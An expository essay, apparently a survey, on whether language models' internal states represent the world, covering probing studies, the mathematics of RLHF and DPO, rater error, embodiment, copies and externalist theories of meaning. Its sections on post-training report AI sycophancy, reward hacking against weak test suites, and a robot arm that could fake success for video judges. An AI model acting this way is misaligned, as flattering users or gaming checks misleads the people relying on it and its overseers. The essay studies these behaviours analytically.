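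Vafa and colleagues later trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets. Its predictions did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed from one set of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned case-by-case methods for continuing orbits rather than the single law that generated them all.

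These results are strong evidence against inferring a general model of the world from accurate predictions, but they leave open whether some internal state in these networks represents a location. Lepori and colleagues distinguish between representing the state of a world and representing the principles that govern how it changes. Othello-GPT gives good evidence of representing the state of a world. The orbit model did badly on the principles, but an internal state could still track where a planet is even if nothing in the network corresponds to gravity.

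The results weaken the argument that predicting text efficiently requires tracking its source. Training favours tracking the source only as far as doing so improves predictions on the training data, and predicting ordinary taxi journeys evidently didn't require a coherent map. Detours exposed the gap because finding a way around them depended on the missing parts of the map. Researchers who find an accurate map by probing familiar examples should therefore also test cases in which a coherent map and a collection of local patterns would give different answers.

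### Improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

Someone can cool a drink with ice, which is ordinary, or with snow, which is unusual. Nobody can cool a drink with fire, and "cooling a drink with yesterday" makes no sense. Lepori and colleagues asked whether language models distinguish these four kinds of event internally. They took most of their examples from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study in which people sorted such sentences very consistently. By that study's estimate, sentences of all four kinds are about equally common in ordinary text, so a model could not separate them just by remembering how often it had seen each sentence.

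For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues recorded a model's activations at the full stops of two matched sentences, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many such sentence pairs. This gave a vector *v* pointing, for example, from impossible towards probable. To classify a new pair of sentences with activations *a* and *b*, they compared *a·v* with *b·v* and labelled the sentence with the larger value as more probable. They tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families on three further datasets.

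In models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors did as well as or better than the probability the model gave to the whole sentence. In smaller models the results were mixed. The most informative examples were those where word associations conflicted with the plausibility of the event. "Microscope" is more closely associated with scientific research than "traveller", but of the two, only a traveller could fund research. The sentence probabilities systematically favoured the microscope, while the vectors usually favoured the traveller. The vectors also reliably separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words.

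This is better evidence against a simple word-association account than the colour study, because simple word statistics pointed to the wrong answer here but recovered most of the match there. This result does not rule out richer patterns in text, such as what kinds of thing people describe as buying or funding something.

The vectors also matched differences of opinion among people. Using projections onto the vectors from Gemma-2-9B, Lepori and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict how many people would call an event possible:

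| Someone is about to stay awake for | Estimate from the vectors | Estimate from sentence probability | People who called it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

People have stayed awake for more than five days, so a state that tracked only what is possible would give five days about the same estimate as five hours. Instead, the estimate for five days fell between those for five hours and five years. The fitting procedure pushed the estimates towards people's answers, so the percentages alone aren't enough to determine what the state represents. But the pattern fits a state that tracks what people find plausible at least as well as one that tracks what is possible.

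It is also unclear what each vector measures. The vector separating probable from improbable events corresponded closely to people's ratings of likelihood. The vector separating improbable from impossible events was related to several things, including likelihood, how easily people could picture the sentence, and whether it was grammatical, so it might partly reflect how odd a sentence is rather than specifically whether it breaks a law of nature.

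Lepori and colleagues describe their evidence that models use these categories as preliminary. They added multiples of the vectors to the activations of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, while the models completed 30 sentence openings. The unaltered Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Its completions included "new song" and "snake" with the vector for impossible events, and "smile" with the vector for nonsense. The unaltered model assigned lower probability to the completions as the researchers moved from the vector for improbable events to those for impossible events and nonsense.

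The experiment compared adding these vectors with no intervention, so it doesn't show how much a random vector of the same length would have disrupted the completions. The vectors for more extreme categories might also have been longer, which could explain part of the ordering. Many completions also didn't fit their intended category. For example, Gemma's completions still included "spoon" with the vector for improbable events. A test closer to Harding's would check whether moving a sentence from "impossible" to "possible" changes how the model answers questions about the event, while leaving the sentence's grammar and topic alone.

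Press coverage went further than the paper. *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, a Neuroscience News article drawing on material from Brown University, suggests that models have something like an understanding of the real world. It reports that the vectors separated improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy, a figure that measures agreement with experts' labels for the sentences. The models in the study had at most 13 billion weights, while the article puts today's largest models at more than a trillion.

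### Separating the world from word statistics

Williams's proposed experiment would address the question that most of these studies leave open by separately adjusting the match to the real capitals and the match to word patterns. Researchers could weaken each match as well as strengthen it, and weakening the one the model relies on should harm its performance more. For a model also trained to give true answers, researchers would score truth instead of probability. Williams notes that the two scores could lead to different conclusions about which match the model relies on.

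The choice of word statistics would matter a great deal. A simple count of which names occur close together would be too weak a comparison, as the sentences about microscopes and travellers suggest. A richer summary of how people write about countries would be fairer, but it would also match the facts more closely, making it harder to change how well the activations match one without changing how well they match the other. Weakening the matches might be more informative than strengthening them, since Chen and colleagues gained little by moving activations towards the right coordinates. The two changes would also need to be of similar size, because the larger one might do more harm simply by disturbing the network more.

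Harding accepts that it may sometimes be impossible to alter the information about one property without altering the information about another. If the two properties are closely correlated in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. Paris is both the capital of France and the French city that people mention most, so testing a model on France alone could not show which property its activations represent. Testing it on Australia and Nigeria could, because the capital is probably not the city that people mention most. The conclusion would extend to France or Poland only if the model handled all these countries by the same mechanism, but the intervention by Merullo and colleagues worked for only some countries.

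## Human ratings, checkable rewards and physical tasks

Post-training can penalise a model for a false statement that people usually write, whereas pre-training does not. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, for example, raters who had heard the news might mark down the answer "Warsaw". The model's weights would then change because someone judged the answer false, even though most text still named Warsaw as the capital. Depending on what determines the reward, internal states might then persist because they help the model give true answers, and not only probable ones.

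### From preferences to a loss

Post-training often starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers. In preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The widely used Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

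*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Further training then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over answers, and π₀ is the distribution it had before preference tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score:

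π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Solving the last equation for the score gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*). The term with *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one comparison:

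*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

The rater preferred *y*⁺ and rejected *y*⁻. Each fraction compares an answer's current probability with its probability before tuning, so its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely. The function σ turns the difference between the two logarithms, scaled by β, into the probability of the rater's choice, and −log turns that probability into a loss, as in pre-training. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer rises to 0.8 and the other falls to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.22 when β is 1, but only to 0.63 when β is 0.1. With a small β, training can therefore reduce the loss further by moving the model further from its starting point.

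Truth does not appear anywhere in this loss. It can affect the weights only by affecting which answer the rater chose.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine DPO with judges who rank answers only by how accurate they are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The tuning makes answers more probable because they are true.
2. It does this partly by strengthening internal states that carry information about the relevant facts and help to produce those answers.
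3. A state that persists because it carried this information has the function of carrying it.
4. The state therefore represents the facts, and it misrepresents them when it fails to fit.

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the model acquires an ultimate function that concerns the world, in addition to its proximate function of predicting tokens. The argument doesn't require the model to be reliable, because a model that sometimes invents things can still have states with this function, just as a deformed heart still has the function of pumping. They think other common criteria also involve the world. For example, whether advice is helpful depends on what happens when someone follows it.

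Williams reaches a similar conclusion about the task of the model as a whole. RLHF tends to remove wrong answers because they are wrong, so a tuned model's task can include giving true ones. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the stronger claim that tuning can turn a model's states into beliefs. A pre-trained model may have states that represent the world, but truth is not part of the standard for any of them, and tuning can add truth to that standard. Having beliefs takes much more than having content, since an edge detector has content but no beliefs.

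*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that preference tuning is too marginal to determine whether a language model has content, because it isn't what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content is a separate matter from being impressive, since many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

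That answers the objection as stated, but a related difficulty remains. Preference tuning works on states that pre-training has already built, and the KL penalty tends to preserve whatever keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before tuning. A state might survive because it helps the model give true answers, or only because the model would write worse prose without it. The argument from post-training applies to a state only if the reward for true answers helped strengthen or preserve it.

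### When the raters are wrong

Raters can reward truth only as far as they can recognise it. This supports the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs.

Suppose raters judge a model's answers to 100 questions and approve an answer only if they believe it. They share a false belief about 10 of the questions. The model gets 90 approvals if it relies on an internal state that tracks the truth, and 100 if it relies on one that tracks the raters' beliefs. Training therefore favours the second state wherever the two differ.

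Better-informed raters reduce the difference. If they share only two false beliefs, the truth-tracking state earns 98 and the other earns 100. If they share none, both earn 100 and the ratings favor neither. In general, the truth-tracking state earns 100 − *k* when the raters share *k* false beliefs, so improving the raters can make the scores equal but can't make the truth-tracking state score higher.

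The rater-belief objection is much stronger when raters share their errors. Suppose instead that each rater is wrong about a different 10 questions, with the errors spread evenly, and that the model cannot tell who will judge its answer. Then 90% of raters believe the truth on every question, so a state that tracks the truth earns 90 points on average, and no other state can do better. Individual mistakes therefore give the objection little support compared with common misconceptions, particularly if developers recruit raters with similar backgrounds.

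A model could also earn all 100 points by combining two states, one that tracks the facts and one that tracks where the raters go wrong. A novelist who knows the right capitals does something similar when changing some of them for an ignorant character. Training would then preserve the first state because it helps with 90 of the questions, and that state could be about the facts even though the function of the model's answers is to please raters. The example therefore shows what training rewards in the model as a whole, but not which states produce the answers. Finding that out would require interventions like those Williams proposes.

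Still, the reward depends more directly on the raters' beliefs than on the facts. The reward for "Warsaw" would stay the same if Poland's capital moved without the raters hearing about it, and would change if they wrongly came to believe that it had moved. Shea's theory sets aside the intentions behind the training, so a defender can't appeal to the fact that raters are supposed to judge truth, not popularity. It is better to point to raters who check their answers. If they look up the capital before they choose, a change in the facts will usually change their judgements too, and the facts then help to explain why the tuned state persists.

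*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more generally that nothing guarantees a model stays connected to the world, because people can alter both the training text and the ratings as they please. Requiring a guarantee asks too much, since an experimenter can also mislead a frog with lead pellets. But pellets shown to an adult frog cause errors, whereas false ratings during training can change what the model's states have the function of tracking.

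Ratings may not even reliably reflect what raters believe. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that ratings may also depend on the rater's condition. The available data typically include the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, but not how long the rater had been working or what they had just read. If tired raters preferred short answers, for instance, training would strengthen the model's internal states that keep answers short.

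### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu raises an objection that would apply even if the raters were never wrong. He accepts that training is a kind of selection and that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy. But a rater compares a text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number, so its contact with the world comes through her. A frog represents its prey and goes hungry itself if it gets things wrong. In preference tuning, the model acquires the states, but the standard comes from the rater's experience.

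Cojocariu illustrates the difference with settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Their use of the word "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air. He says its associations would begin to shift only when the settlers' writing entered its training data. Ratings from the settlers could presumably correct it too, but that correction would also come from their contact with Mars, not the model's.

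The example shows less than it seems to, because a frog's detector would also keep responding to small, dark, moving things in a place where all of them were poisonous, and that wouldn't show that the detector had no content. Cojocariu's better point is that the frog's state stops when the fly leaves, whereas the model's state when it discusses fire doesn't depend on a fire being nearby.

It is less clear that a borrowed connection prevents a system from having content. The examples of uranium and the trained pigeon suggest that it doesn't, though Cojocariu could answer that people and pigeons already have their own contact with the world to build on. His objection does show that a model's content, if it has any, has a different origin from an animal's. To show that the model has no content, he also needs his view that grounding begins with encounters that matter to an organism.

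### Agreeing with the user

AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues on preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training AI systems to score well on models of the raters' preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

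Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference tuning makes sycophancy worse. They analyze the ideal solution to the RLHF objective for prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Weak tuning makes agreement more common if agreeable answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong tuning can make it more common even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeable answers have extremely high scores.

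The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before tuning, because tuning amplifies an existing tendency. Suppose every agreeable answer scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1. A model that agreed with the false claim half the time will then agree about 73% of the time. A model that strongly favoured the correct answer, agreeing only 1% of the time, will still agree less than 3% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived a penalty for agreement that stops tuning from making sycophancy worse while changing the tuned model as little as possible.

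Sycophancy suggests that a tuned state might also track the user's beliefs. These can differ from the raters' beliefs, because a rater may prefer a polite answer without accepting the claim it supports. In that case, a model that tracked only the raters' beliefs would score lower than one that also tracked what the user wants to hear. This counts against the assumption that tuning rewards answers simply for being true. But a model might have a state that tracks the facts and override it to give a sycophantic answer. It would still need that state for questions where the user gives no hint of an opinion.

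### Proofs, tests and radar

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that rewards can come from results that a program verifies automatically, as well as from ratings. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whatever anyone believes about the theorem. Suppose the 100 questions are mathematical, the raters are wrong about 10 of them, and a checker now gives the reward. The truth-tracking state earns 100 and the state that tracks the raters' beliefs earns 90, a reversal that no improvement in the raters could have produced.

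Checkable rewards also weaken Cojocariu's claim that the standard comes from raters in contact with the world. People wrote the checker, but they don't judge individual proofs. He could still object that the model deals only in symbols. A proof is made of symbols, so a sceptic can say the model's states represent which strings the checker accepts. Programming is a slightly better case against this objection, because the reward depends on what a program does when a computer runs it.

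For many everyday facts, a checkable reward still depends on human knowledge. A program can mark "Warsaw" right or wrong by comparing it with a list of answers, but somebody had to write the list. If the list is out of date, training will reward the outdated answer, just as misinformed raters would.

Automatic graders can also fail to test for what their designers wanted. If a program is supposed to sort any list, but the tests use only five lists, a program that stores the five sorted lists will pass. Developers have repeatedly reported that models exploit gaps like this, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Shapira and colleagues treat a systematic bias in a verifiable reward as a failure of specification, because a correct checker would distinguish good answers from bad ones. In preference tuning, by contrast, a bias in the reward is evidence of what the raters prefer.

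This distinction matters to an engineer but makes little difference to teleosemantics, because whatever earned the reward explains why the state persisted, whether or not anybody intended it. If passing the tests and doing the task always coincided in training, the reward does not determine which of them the state tracks, and the state's content may be indeterminate. If they diverged and the model earned more reward by passing the tests, training favoured a state that tracks the tests. The reward model in RLHF creates the same risk, since a language model can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, even if no rater would like it. DPO removes this particular risk because it trains directly on the raters' choices.

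Rewards can also come from measurements of the world. *LangRetrieval* (2026) trains a network to write descriptions of the weather that help a second system estimate radar images from satellite data. The reward is the critical success index, which divides correct detections by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms. *LangRetrieval* calls this a purely physical reward, since it depends on what the radar recorded rather than on anyone's opinion of the descriptions.

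A state that raises this score is plausibly about the weather, or at least about radar echoes. But if the phrase "scattered showers" happened to help the second system with thunderstorms, the score would reward using it for thunderstorms. A physical reward can therefore connect a model's internal states to the world even if the model uses words in ways that no English speaker would recognise.

### Cameras and bodies

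Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They argue that the right training could give a text-only model states that are about the world. Training on images as well as text may not do so. For example, CLIP learned to make the vectors of matching images and captions more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar, and they doubt that this gave its states any function beyond matching images with text.

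Their verdict on CLIP seems too harsh by their own standards. A dog in front of the camera explains both the picture and the caption "our new puppy", so tracking dogs should help a model to match them. If efficiency can favour states about the world when a model predicts text, it should also favour them to some extent when a model matches pictures to captions.

The robot SayCan is a better example of a body that adds no grounding. Its language model breaks a spoken request into simple actions, which other components carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so they cannot give its states new functions. Similarly, some models that accept images attach a visual network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. On this account, such a system keeps whatever grounding its language model already had.

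Training can also join vision, language and action in one network, as in RT-2 and OpenVLA. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series to these examples. These models learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's parts, and recorded movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of the models' states persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result in the world.

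The strength of this argument depends on the training. If a robot model learns only to reproduce recorded movements, its loss measures how closely it matches the recording, so it is much like a text predictor. But an arm might instead get a reward only when it lifts a cup. If somebody takes the cup away but feeds the same image to the camera, the arm closes on nothing and earns no reward, just as a frog gets no food if the fly disappears but the light reaching its eye stays the same. Next-token prediction and ratings from misinformed people don't provide a training signal that changes in this way when the world changes but the input doesn't. Even for the arm, the result depends on how the system measures success. If people judge from a video, the arm could earn the reward by placing its gripper so that it only appears to hold the cup.

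In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks why the discussion treated images and bodies separately when even the simplest insect combines perception and action in a continuous loop. He also points out that engineers tune an industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, until its states guide it to success. If that is enough to give states content, the controller's states have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't think content requires a mind, but it shows that their claim is modest.

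Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera would not ground a language model, but for a different reason. He thinks grounding comes from a sequence of encounters, from a particular place in the world, with things that matter to the one encountering them. Training on large batches of recordings has none of this structure. A robot that learned by trial and error in a single body would encounter things in sequence and from a particular place. It is harder to say whether anything would matter to it, because failing to lift a cup doesn't threaten its existence as hunger threatens a frog's.

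The claim that a model does not need a body depends on the argument from post-training, or on the more tentative one from pre-training. If ratings lead models to track what people believe rather than the facts, a text-only model could still acquire content about proofs and programs from checkable rewards. To acquire content about cups and rivers, it would need raters whose judgements follow the facts closely, or a reward that depends on the cups and rivers themselves.

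## Deployment, copies and borrowed meaning

A model's weights normally stop changing when it goes into use. On a teleosemantic theory, its states then keep whatever functions training gave them, so their content seems settled. But if content depends on the past, exact duplicates can differ in content. The theory also has to account for what people do with a finished model.

### Duplicates without a history

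Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, is an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Landau and Keren describe the case as one of the most influential challenges to teleosemantics. Swampman works just as an ordinary person does, but he has no past in which evolution or learning could have given his states functions. Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman's states would have no settled content. But on Shea's account learning can create functions, so Swampman could soon acquire some content. If he burned his hand on a stove and learned to avoid it, the state that stopped him from touching it again would have the kind of history that gives a state a function.

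This case has two versions for language models. In one, a network's random weights before training happen to equal those of a finished chatbot. This is possible, but even if the network had only a billion weights and each could take only two values, the chance would be one in 2 to the power of a billion. In the other, a network reaches the chatbot's exact weights through pre-training alone, without any preference tuning.

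On the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, content requires a history of selection. The states of the chance network therefore have no content, even though the network would output "Warsaw" if asked for the capital of Poland. The pre-trained duplicate does have such a history, but only for predicting text. Text prediction may give its states the function of tracking the world in some domains, but they have no functions that depend on ratings for accuracy. The same pattern of activations might therefore represent Poland's capital in the chatbot and only the usual end of a sentence in its duplicate.

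The chance network also has a weaker claim to meaning than Swampman. He begins to learn at once, but if the network is deployed with fixed weights, its successes and failures do not affect which of its states persist.

### Copies with different pasts

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that it is absurd for identical models to differ in whether they understand language. He criticizes the philosopher Patrick Butlin and the 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which he reads as saying that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer to things. Suppose a pre-trained model, A, already handles dialogue so well that tuning leaves all its weights unchanged. The tuned model, B, is then identical to A, but on this view only B understands language. If people share both models online and others copy them, some of the files will understand language and others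 won't, although no inspection could tell them apart.

Tuning that changes nothing is a weaker example than it looks. In direct preference optimisation, the loss compares the model with itself before tuning, so the loss on every pair of answers starts at 0.69, and training changes the weights unless the gradients cancel out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ideal solution leaves a model unchanged only if all the answers it might give to a prompt have the same score. So if tuning changes nothing, the feedback probably didn't favour any of the model's answers over the others. A teleosemanticist can say that such feedback selected nothing, and that A and B therefore have the same content.

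This reply doesn't work when two different histories lead to the same weights. Søgaard imagines one company tuning a copy of a model to be non-sexist and another tuning a copy to be socialist, with identical results. He asks whether the same output would mean different things in the two models. Teleosemanticists have to accept that the models' internal states might differ in content. This may be less strange than it sounds, since photographs of two identical twins could match in every pixel and still show different people, because a different twin stood in front of the camera each time.

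The objection is stronger when it concerns understanding, as Søgaard's does. Understanding a language seems to be at least partly an ability, and identical models have the same abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models have states with content, so they can accept that copies differ in what their states are about without saying that one copy understands more than another.

Coelho Mollo and Millière want a theory of content to help predict what happens when researchers alter a model's states, but identical copies respond identically to every such change. A difference in history between the copies helps explain how the weights came about and which answers count as failures, but it doesn't help predict what either copy will do next.

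Søgaard also considers the reply that an outside influence gives a model meaning only if it is strong enough to change the model. He objects that two models could then differ only in the hundredth decimal place of one weight, and only one of them would have meaning. But gradual processes usually produce borderline cases. In evolution, for example, there was presumably no first frog with an internal state about prey. Teleosemantics also makes content depend on a network's history rather than on how similar its weights are to another's, and nearly identical networks can have very different histories.

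### Learning from a prompt

A model can pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a source of temporary functions that concern the world. Besides the colour experiment, their 2023 preprint describes one in which Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds with text characters. The position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". After seeing examples of some of these words, GPT-3, unlike smaller models, could apply related words in new worlds, even when the researchers rotated the worlds.

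In a rotated world, "north" might point to the right of the page. The correct answer depends on the examples in the prompt rather than on how people usually draw maps, so training could not have kept a state for tracking this particular north. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a function that disappears when the task ends is quite unlike the human case. They add that a prompt can set a standard of truth. Some companies, for example, place hidden instructions to be honest before the user's message.

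As with the colour experiment, though, no state persists because it met the standard in the prompt, unless the user then corrects the model's attempts. It may be better to say that a general ability passes its function on to what it produces, as Millikan says of the mechanisms that form beliefs. Hill and colleagues (2020), whose experiment the preprint also describes, trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional environment. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" for each. The objects then changed places, and the agent had to obey instructions such as "pick up a dax". Training rewarded success, so it favoured a general ability to connect new names with objects. When the agent is given a new name after training, the connection it forms gets its function from that ability, and the connection is wrong if it leads to another object. The agent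 can form this connection without any change to its weights.

Something similar could be true of language models. Documents often introduce a term or pattern and then keep using it, so pre-training favours an ability to pick up patterns from earlier in a text. But the function that this ability passes on may only be to continue the document as its writer would. If so, in-context learning doesn't remove the doubt about whether text prediction gives states functions that concern the world. The case is stronger for a model also rewarded for completing new tasks correctly, provided the rewards depended on the world.

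### Selecting and reusing finished models

Søgaard notes that language models are trained to predict tokens but that people also select them for their capabilities, in a more evolutionary sense. Suppose a company tunes ten versions of a model, tests them on factual questions, copies the best one to thousands of servers and deletes the others. This is differential copying, so it meets even the narrow definition of selection, which gradient descent seems not to meet. If a state helped the winning version answer more questions correctly, the company copied that state partly for this reason.

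A single choice among ten versions can contribute only a little to the meaning of a system's internal categories. It supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, roughly as much as three yes-or-no answers. That is too little to determine the content of thousands of categories separately. The choice also cannot favour a state that all ten versions share.

Selection by developers would matter more for the chance network. If somebody copied it because they noticed its answers were true, its states would begin to acquire a history. The same applies to Søgaard's copies of A. People who keep and share a model because it answers well give later copies a past that resembles B's. The difference between the two families of copies might then shrink over time, even though no weights changed.

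Using a model for a new purpose does not by itself change the content of its internal states. Suppose a model has a state that tracks hesitant prose, because hesitancy helped it to predict text. A hospital discovers that this state is often active when the model reads letters by people with early dementia, and uses it as a screening test. If the state is active for a letter by someone who is merely tired, the test is wrong, but the state has correctly registered hesitant prose. The content "dementia" belongs to the hospital's interpretation. The state's own content could change if the hospital retrained the model on its diagnoses, or repeatedly kept the versions of the model that screened patients best.

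### Agents with notes and tools

Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with a stored memory, a search tool or the ability to run programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such an agent has the content. It could be the language model, a component that makes plans, the temporary state of the whole system, or a process that passes through several tools over time.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests an answer in its discussion of language agents, which store representations in natural language. On one theory of mind, believing something means having an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. Some philosophers call the system of such representations a language of thought. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents meet this theory's conditions for belief and that their language of thought is English. The content would then belong to sentences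 that anyone can read, as well as to directions in activation space.

Suppose an agent writes "The conference is in Warsaw" in a file, and the organisers then move the conference to Kraków. The next day, the language model reads the file and the agent buys a ticket to Warsaw. The note is false, but the model's own state may not be. The state is false if it represents where the conference is, but accurate if it represents what the note says.

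A teleosemanticist would ask what the feedback shaped. If developers trained the model on whole tasks and rewarded it for buying the right ticket, its habits of writing and consulting notes persisted because the notes carried facts from one step to the next. Each new note would inherit that function, and so might the model's state after reading it. If the developers instead attached a file to a finished model, the feedback did not shape how the model uses the file, just as the robot SayCan's successes did not affect its language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems may need a more modular theory, in which different components acquire content through different histories.

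The note "The conference is in Warsaw" seems to give the conference's location even if an AI system was never trained to use notes, because that is what the words mean in English. This suggests that some of the content in AI systems comes from a language that people already share.

### Words that belong to a community

Someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him by name. In Saul Kripke's influential account, a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to an original naming. If a language model can join such a chain, its word "Warsaw" refers to the city because the model learned the word from people whose uses lead back to the city, even if none of its internal states has the function of tracking Warsaw.

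This is a form of externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who wrote *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to a program that estimates risk. As Søgaard summarises their example, people label past cases "high risk" or "low risk", compare the network's outputs with those labels and adjust its weights to bring the two closer. This history contributes to what the output "high risk" means, so nobody could settle its meaning by examining the network alone. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend an externalist view of language models, in which a word's place in an existing language may matter more than the psychology of whatever produces it.

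Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make the weaker claim that a model's new sentences can have derived meaning, because the model copies words from its training text and arranges them in ways sensitive to what made that text intelligible. They reserve basic meaning for the words of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. An account of derived meaning has difficulty with a name that the model has just invented for something new, because the name has no earlier use to derive its meaning from.

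Kripke also required speakers to intend to refer to the same thing as the people from whom they got the name. If language models have no intentions, they cannot meet this condition. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod looks for theories of language that don't have this condition. He starts with Gareth Evans's theory, in which a name belongs to a practice, a shared body of information about whatever has the name. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add information about it. Consumers use the name by drawing on what producers contributed, as everyone now does with "Aristotle".

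Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. They have stored much of the information associated with names, and they can rephrase and expand on it. They depend on people to connect their words to the world, but so does anyone who talks about Aristotle. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular practice, partly to settle which of several people or places with the same name the speaker means. Grindrod suggests that later conversation could settle this instead. If a model mentions Paris and the discussion goes on to Texas, that might make the name refer to Paris, Texas.

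Grindrod also uses Millikan's theory of language, which differs from her theory of mental states. A word or grammatical form persists because using it benefits both speakers and hearers. For example, people keep making statements because statements often give hearers true beliefs. A new use of a word inherits its function if that function helps explain why the word appeared again. Ants that trace a word in the sand do so by coincidence, whereas a language model produces a word because it learned from past uses, which existed because the word served its function.

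It is easy to count too much as meaningful use. A program that knows only which word most often follows the previous one has also learned from past uses. Grindrod says this program's analysis is too shallow, whereas a language model has picked up the factors that led people to choose their words. That seems to make meaningful use a matter of degree. Søgaard objects to purely externalist views using the example of a model that has learned only that full stops often come before capital letters. The model is causally connected to an enormous amount of text, but nobody would say it understands any of it.

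In his other example, two models learn from a single sentence to complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One associates "door" with slamming and the other associates it with Benny. Because they learned from the same text, a purely externalist account gives no reason to say that the first understands the sentence better. The example is a good reason to include internal structure in an account of understanding, but a weaker objection to the claim that "door" means the same thing in both outputs.

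Butlin's *Sharing our concepts with machines* (2021) argues that a machine that uses the words of a human language correctly understands the language only if it also has concepts that refer to the same things as at least some common words in it. He doubts that text prediction alone can provide these concepts, but thinks chatbots could share human concepts because they would rely heavily on what people tell them about the world.

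As Søgaard describes them, Butlin's criteria begin with deference to experts. If a chatbot learns that experts don't count whales as fish, it must be disposed to stop representing them as fish. It must also treat repeated uses of a word as about the same thing without working this out each time, and its concept must vary with what the concept is about.

Søgaard replies that language models without human feedback also meet these criteria, if the people who wrote the training text count as experts. But pre-training gives weight to whatever people write often, whether or not they know the subject. A sycophantic chatbot is hardly better, because it may give up a correct belief when any user objects. A chatbot whose weights are fixed might also accept a correction about whales but lose it when the conversation ends. Whether a system meets Butlin's criterion therefore depends on details of its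 training and memory, not just on whether it is a language model or a chatbot.

Appealing to a community does not avoid the problem of duplicates either. Grindrod points out that a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words had never referred to anything. If that language happened to have exactly the same strings as English, training on it could produce the same weights as training on English. On the community view, "Warsaw is in Poland" would then be a true sentence when it came from the model trained on English, but a meaningless string when it came from the other model.

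### An output and the state behind it

A simple program that stores only which words follow which might print "Warsaw is in Poland". If its output counts as English, the sentence is about Warsaw and is true. Yet the internal state that produced it may be only about pairs of words, or have no content.

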